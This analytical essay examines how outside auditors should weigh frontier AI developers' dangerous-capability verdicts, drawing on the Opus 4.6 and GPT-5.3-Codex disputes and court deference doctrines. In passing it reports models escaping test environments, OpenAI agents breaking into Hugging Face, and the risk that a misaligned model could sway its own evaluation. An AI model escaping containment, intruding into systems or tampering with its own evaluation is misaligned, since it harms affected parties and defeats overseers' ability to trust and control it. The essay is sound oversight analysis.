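Under the Code, however, outsiders mainly run their own evaluations. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models too, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company searches for an evaluator and can't find one. These tests can cast doubt on a verdict, but they don't show whether the developer's procedure is sound.

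Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself, either because a company's documents aren't enough to show whether the company has complied or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. If a company refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

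Such an evaluation differs from an audit because the Commission is a regulator gathering its own evidence. It can reach a different conclusion about the model and act on it, and the developer doesn't choose or pay the testers. But the Commission uses this power only when it sees a reason to, whereas an Illinois auditor will come every year. The yearly audit is therefore more likely to examine a developer that tests carelessly but has never attracted attention.

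### "Operating as intended" in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord, as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, describes four layers of controls and audits. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, especially in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems. An outside "auditor or evaluator" will assess whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An independent committee of the board will receive the reports.

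The phrase "operating as intended" resembles the language of accountants' tests of controls. Under that reading, an auditor would check only that the virology test ran as the developer planned, even if the plan was poor. But a developer presumably intends its detection methods to catch dangerous models, so the phrase could also justify a demanding series of known-answer tests. Neither kind of check would require the auditor to judge whether each pass or fail result was correct.

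The companies also promised to ensure that their models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. This promise makes the security of the test environment part of the auditor's job.

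The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee it. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it has no penalties and no federal agency to supervise compliance. It also sets no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

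Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord. An auditor who started on 31 December might have to wait a month for the standards.

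The White House's December statement also describes the auditor's job differently from the accord. The accord has the outsider assess a company's controls, but the statement refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". Taken literally, this would involve continuing work on the models themselves and probably some judgement about whether they are safe. This may just be loose wording in a press statement, but companies that hire auditors based on it could end up buying very different services.

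Avani Desai made a similar complaint in November, objecting in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026). Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was assessing. The other might agree on a narrow scope, and customers might mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

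Desai's article discloses that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. The company could gain from the minimum qualifications she recommends, particularly if they favoured accredited firms. Her description of the gap is still accurate, and Mondaq also notes that the accord doesn't identify the auditors. The Illinois Act is more specific. It requires auditors to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety and bans the most obvious financial ties.

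### Evaluators inside the company

The evaluators that Anthropic has begun to admit to its offices have a much broader remit than an Illinois auditor or one hired under the accord. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI has promised something similar, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

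Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

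Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about the company's systems. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, which covers the procedures, whether Anthropic followed them, and the verdicts. In the virology test, an evaluator with METR's access could read the protocol and the log, ask the biologists about the 18 disputed answers, and publish an opinion on whether the model should have passed.

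Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of access for Anthropic's outside evaluators. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic had a veto over METR's earlier reviews but can no longer veto its publications. It can still require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

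Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But no law obliges Anthropic to keep METR, whereas a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. The published terms also don't list what METR must check, such as whether every test run appears in the log. METR's judgement about what to check may well be better than a fixed list, but readers need to know what it examined before they can take its silence about a particular test as reassuring.

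In an earlier project, METR used wide access to non-public Anthropic data to produce two assessments, published on 5 November. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said this work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This directly challenges a single verdict, and neither the Illinois Act nor the accord clearly requires an auditor to make such a challenge.

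Readers can't check much of the reasoning in the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn different conclusions from it. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up their research.

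## How much deference a developer's individual verdict should get

An auditor who has checked a developer's method still has to tell readers how far they can rely on each passing result. The Illinois test of whether a company has "substantially complied" doesn't settle this, because a developer can follow its framework and still misjudge a model. The auditor could accept every verdict that comes from a sound procedure, ignore the developer's verdicts and have outsiders retest the models, or trust some verdicts more than others.

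### Accept, measure afresh or defer by degrees

The best argument for accepting a developer's verdicts is that the developer usually knows the model better than anyone else. Its staff have worked with the model for months and have versions that don't refuse questions. An outsider with a few weeks may do worse. If the outsider's tests miss 30 per cent of dangerous models and the developer's miss 10 per cent, replacing the developer's verdicts with the outsider's would triple the number of dangerous models that pass. Developers also have more reason to invest in a good procedure if its verdicts will be accepted.

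OpenAI came close to this position in February 2026, when a watchdog criticised its release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. A spokesperson replied that the model had "completed our full testing and governance process" (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI doesn't hold the position fully, since it also had outside organisations test the model. The position's weakness is that a procedure settles only the questions it covers. When a model becomes too capable for the tests, somebody has to make a judgement that the auditor's approval of the tests doesn't cover.

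People who favour fresh measurement think that companies shouldn't produce the numbers by which others judge them. Small differences in set-up can make those numbers impossible to compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the company's own run of a rival model, GPT-5.2-Codex, on a set of programming tasks. The rival scored 57.5 per cent with one harness and 64.7 per cent with OpenAI's own. Under one version of their plan, a company would give independent testers access to a nearly finished model at least a week before release. The testers would use the same method for every company and publish the results at launch, much as Euro NCAP has done with crash tests for new cars since 1997.

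Standard tests would make companies easier to compare, but somebody would still have to decide whether 46 per cent on the virology questions amounts to "significant" help. A week is also less time than the invented developer spent on prompting alone. An auditor who gives the developer's view no weight ignores evidence, particularly when staff who know the model well think it is dangerous and the outside tests have found nothing.

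Brundage and colleagues favour having auditors take less on trust at each higher assurance level. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and a new release or a serious incident would prompt another review. The degree of deference depends mostly on how much the auditor can see, but two verdicts from the same audit, with the same access, could still deserve very different amounts of trust.

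### How courts decide when to defer

American courts have several levels of deference. On a question of law, an appeals court normally gives no weight to the trial judge's answer, because appeal judges can read a statute just as well. An outside auditor can likewise read a frontier AI framework as well as the company that wrote it.

Courts defer more to government agencies, but expect them to explain their decisions. In 1981, the US road safety agency scrapped a rule that would have required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers were planning to meet it almost entirely with automatic belts that owners could easily detach, so the agency concluded that the rule might no longer save many lives. Insurers sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against the agency, which had never explained why it didn't simply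 require airbags.

The Court said judges should not substitute their own judgement for the agency's. But an agency has to examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Its decision fails if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Judges also can't uphold a decision for a reason the agency didn't give. The Court sent the question back to the agency for further consideration, without deciding that cars should have airbags.

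An auditor could treat a developer's verdict the same way. The developer would have to explain how it got from the evidence to a pass, and the auditor would send back any verdict that ignored something important. The auditor would not decide whether the model was dangerous.

Company directors get even more deference. Under the business judgment rule, courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company, so they won't second-guess a decision even if it turns out badly. Directors can lose this protection by failing to inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, with no written analysis of what it was worth.

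Directors can also lose this deference through a conflict of interest. If most of the board has a personal stake in a deal, the directors normally have to prove that the deal was entirely fair, in both price and process.

A developer that wants to launch a model has a stake in a pass. Corporate lawyers wouldn't usually call this a conflict, because the directors and the shareholders both gain from the launch. But audits of dangerous capabilities are meant to protect people outside the company, who bear much of the risk and had no say in choosing its directors. The exception for conflicts therefore seems a better guide to AI verdicts than the general rule of deference.

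### Reasons to trust a verdict more or less

A verdict deserves more trust if the developer set a numerical criterion in advance and the result missed it by a wide margin. Other reasons for trust are several kinds of evidence that could fail for different reasons, good results on known-answer tests, and criticism from inside the company before the decision. At Anthropic, a separate team reviews and critiques the capability report on each model before the company reaches a verdict.

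Some questions also require knowledge that outsiders lack. Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns whether a model could do the work of the company's entry-level researchers, and few outsiders know what that work involves.

Commercial pressure is a reason for less deference, because at both Anthropic and OpenAI, people responsible for a launch also make the final decision on the verdict. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on Opus 4.6. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows its leaders to reject those recommendations, with oversight from a board committee.

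Developers also get little feedback. A lender finds out within a few years which borrowers have defaulted, while a developer may never learn that it wrongly passed a model. Staff may also be short of time, as when Anthropic disclosed that time pressure had led its staff to use Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to test it. Anthropic didn't think this created a significant risk, because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals, but it warned that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation this way.

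These reasons for distrust apply much less when a developer decides that a model has reached a threshold. A company gains little by exaggerating a danger when it will lose time and customers as a result, so an auditor concerned with safety can usually accept such a verdict without further checks.

### The survey behind the Claude Opus 4.6 verdict

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It had built automated tests with preset scores below which it could easily rule this out. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those scores, so the tests could no longer easily rule it out. In one test, the model made a piece of code run 427 times faster, above the cutoff of 300 times, which Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work.

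Once the model reached these scores, Anthropic could no longer use the tests to rule out that it could replace a researcher, though the scores didn't prove that it could. The company therefore relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees. The survey had no preset cutoff. Anthropic wrote only that it would "broadly expect" many positive answers about a model that had reached the threshold.

Anthropic followed up only with the five employees whose first answers were alarming. It said several of them had given answers that seemed inconsistent. Some, for example, had also said the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help. It was reasonable to ask about this, and METR found no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic did not describe a rule, set in advance, for deciding which answers to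 query.

Anthropic had also changed whom it surveyed, deliberately including people in other roles after earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models. It argued that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but that people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do. The new group reported smaller productivity gains than earlier groups, and some of that difference could come from the choice of people rather than the model.

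The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that Anthropic had released the model based on an employee survey when its usual tests could no longer rule out the capability. He still thought the release was right, but thought the process was unlikely to give reliable answers for later models.

Anthropic called its argument that the model had not reached the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said it was in a "gray zone". It therefore prepared a sabotage risk report, which its policy would have required if the model had reached the threshold. The only other requirement was a level of security that Anthropic already had, so an error in the verdict would have had less effect than it might seem, at least on what the policy formally required.

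An auditor who accepts verdicts from sound procedures would have had no such verdict to accept here, because the procedure could no longer produce one. Fresh measurement worked better, since METR's own tests helped persuade it that Anthropic's verdict was right. An auditor deferring by degrees would have placed little trust in the verdict itself, but Anthropic's precautions made checking it less urgent.

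The same system card has a clearer case of a changed criterion. Anthropic had experts use the model to help write protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus, then counted the critical errors in each protocol, out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, it would have treated an average below 4.5 errors as an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6 it lowered the figure to 1.8, which makes the warning harder to trigger. Anthropic said that further analysis and expert advice had led it to think the new figure better represented the difficulties people would face in a laboratory. The average with Opus 4.6 was 6.6 errors, so the model would not have triggered the warning under either criterion.

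### OpenAI's reading of its own framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in the same week, and it was the first model the company treated as having High hacking capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable, but couldn't rule it out because the model had met the warning thresholds on all three hacking tests. In one test, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 9 for the best earlier model.

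The dispute was about what OpenAI had to do next. Its *Preparedness Framework* has a table of requirements for each level of capability. For High hacking capability, these include misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, meant to contain a model that deceives its developer or works against it. The list sets no further condition, but the column beside it, which describes the risks, refers to models that could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

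OpenAI wrote in the system card that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both abilities, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. A breach could have legal consequences, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

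The critics have the better reading of the framework. Ten months before the dispute, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had identified hacking as the only category that triggered such safeguards. But the phrase about autonomy was in the framework from the start, so OpenAI didn't make up the connection afterwards.

An auditor needn't defer to OpenAI on what the words mean. Courts sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own rules, but in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) the Supreme Court limited this to rules that are still genuinely ambiguous after a judge has tried to interpret them. It also ruled out deference to a reading that an agency adopts after the fact to defend itself. OpenAI would have trouble meeting that standard, because it published its clarification along with the model it applied to.

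Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on proxies, such as a set of programming tasks. A spokesperson said that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion.

Outside evidence was mixed. The model couldn't complete any of the multi-stage hacking scenarios run by the security company Irregular. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that the model consistently failed to keep its reasoning coherent between stages or to adapt when its assumptions were wrong. But testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI itself thought the simulated network attacks suggested improved autonomy on long tasks.

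The most telling criticism is that OpenAI treated hacking and autonomy differently. It assumed that the model had High hacking capability because it couldn't rule that out, but concluded that the model hadn't shown autonomy even though it lacked a robust test for it. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, thezvi praised the first decision and argued that the same logic should have applied to the second. The difference mattered because OpenAI acknowledged that its internal monitoring wouldn't have been adequate for the formal safeguards report that such cases call for.

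The argument returned in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* that the founder of the Midas Project said the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy. Several experts also thought the models had reached the framework's Critical level for hacking, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI didn't answer specific questions about that level and said it would publish a technical report after a thorough review. These were later models, so the break-in doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex.

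It does show why a missing test deserved attention in February. That July, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. By August it was also preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

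### Whether research at Anthropic had doubled in speed

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of research speed. A finding like this is hard for an auditor to check independently, because it compares the company's progress with what the company would have achieved without AI. Nobody can observe the latter, and the company holds most of the evidence for estimating it.

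The answer also depends on whether employees' productivity or the speed of the whole project has to double. In the survey on Opus 4.6, the median employee already estimated that the model had raised their own productivity by 100 per cent. But doubling the speed of some tasks does not double the speed of the project. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI doubles the speed of coding, the project takes 75 per cent as long, so it moves only a third faster. METR's experiments with software developers also led it to doubt that people can judge such effects accurately. The employees' estimates are therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding.

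The word "sustained" adds another difficulty, because staff can't have observed a lasting effect of a model they have only just finished. A verdict at release therefore has to rely partly on earlier models and a forecast. METR's November conclusion that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold is a reason for caution, but doesn't settle whether the finding on Opus 5.5 was right. Anthropic may have had good reasons to redact much of METR's evidence, but they don't give an auditor who hasn't seen it a reason to defer.

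An auditor could ask Anthropic to define "sustained" and "research speed" before the next model is ready, then check whether it used the same definitions. This would be an ordinary part of auditing a method, and it would make the next verdict easier to trust.

### When an auditor should stop deferring

The four conditions below, and the extra weight given to severe harm, draw on these disputes, the legal rules and accountants' practice, and are not a published standard. They apply to pass results.

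An auditor should look again at any result near the threshold. In the virology test, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. If the auditor requires a gap of two standard errors, any score above 43 per cent is too close to the cutoff of 50, so the reported score of 46 needs a second look. Where there is no number, the developer's own description may be enough to prompt a review, as when Anthropic wrote that its margin was unclear. This condition misses a dangerous model that scores very low because it was poorly prompted. Only known-answer tests and a sample of transcripts are likely to catch that.

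The auditor should also look more closely at a verdict if the developer changed the criterion after seeing the data. This often takes little work, because the auditor can apply the old criterion to the new result. Anthropic's virus protocols would have passed under either figure, so the change needs an explanation but no new test. A developer could avoid this scrutiny by never setting a criterion, so the auditor should treat a missing criterion as a changed one. Both Anthropic's survey and OpenAI's judgement about autonomy would then need a closer look.

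The auditor should also stop deferring when the developer overrides a rule it set in advance. An override is sometimes right, such as doing a second run when the plan called for one but the search tool broke. But the developer should have to justify the exception with evidence, and the auditor should check that evidence directly. Overrides in the cautious direction don't need this scrutiny.

Conflicting evidence is harder to use because almost any large set of tests produces some conflicting results. An auditor who reopened every mixed verdict would repeat the mistake Justice Stevens criticised in *Joiner*, which was to expect each piece of evidence to be enough on its own. A sensible limit is to reopen a verdict only if the contrary evidence could have changed it and the developer hasn't explained why it didn't. OpenAI's verdict on autonomy meets both conditions, because the company reported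 signs of greater autonomy in the simulated attacks and never reconciled them with that verdict.

Severe and irreversible harm can't be a condition on its own, because nearly every verdict about dangerous capabilities involves it. It should instead make the auditor quicker to act on the four conditions. Suppose a recheck costs $1 million and has an even chance of catching a wrong pass. Suppose also that a dangerous model, once released, has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. That is a modest figure by the standards of OpenAI, whose framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the model has a 2.6 per cent chance of being dangerous after its pass, the expected saving from a recheck is

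0.026 × 0.5 × 0.001 × $100 billion = $1.3 million

The recheck is barely worth its cost. At a 0.6 per cent chance of danger the saving is $300,000, and at 11.6 per cent it is $5.8 million. The one in 1,000 figure is a guess, and the saving changes in proportion to it. But the calculation shows why the same doubt about a verdict should matter more when the possible harm is greater.

An auditor who doubts a developer's verdict can withdraw deference in stages. The auditor first asks for an explanation, as the Supreme Court did in *State Farm*. If the explanation isn't convincing, the auditor repeats the part of the work in doubt, such as by having new biologists mark the disputed answers. The auditor, or a better-qualified outsider, decides the verdict afresh only if the doubt remains. If the risk is severe, the developer should apply the extra safeguards in the meantime, because a delayed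 launch is easier to reverse than the release of a weapon recipe.

### Whether these conditions bring back the result audit

A critic could say that an auditor who reopens verdicts is auditing results again, and so loses the advantages of a method audit, which costs less, exposes less confidential information and requires less expertise.

This is true of the verdicts that the auditor reopens and decides afresh, but finding out which ones to reopen takes little extra work. The auditor can see from the run log, the dated criteria, the list of exclusions and the decision memo whether a score was close, a criterion changed or somebody set a rule aside. A method auditor needs those records anyway, and can read them without deciding whether the model is dangerous. Many cases will also be settled by a good explanation or by marking a few answers again.

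The savings depend on how many verdicts meet a condition. Suppose three of the invented developer's twelve verdicts do, and one of the twelve is wrong. If a verdict that meets a condition is five times as likely to be the wrong one as a verdict that meets none, the chance that the wrong verdict is among those three is 15 in 24, or about 63 per cent. Three verdicts chosen at random would include it 25 per cent of the time. The factor of five is an assumption, because nobody has measured how much more often verdicts that meet a condition are wrong. Auditors could estimate the factor by occasionally rechecking a verdict that met none of the conditions.

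If ten of the twelve verdicts met a condition, the critic would be right about the cost. This could well happen as models become too capable for their tests, because more results will then fall near a threshold or depend on judgement. But the auditor would also have learned that the method no longer settles most of the questions the developer uses it for. The developer could then build harder tests, or assume that its models have reached the threshold and add the safeguards. Otherwise it would have to let outsiders redo most of its verdicts.
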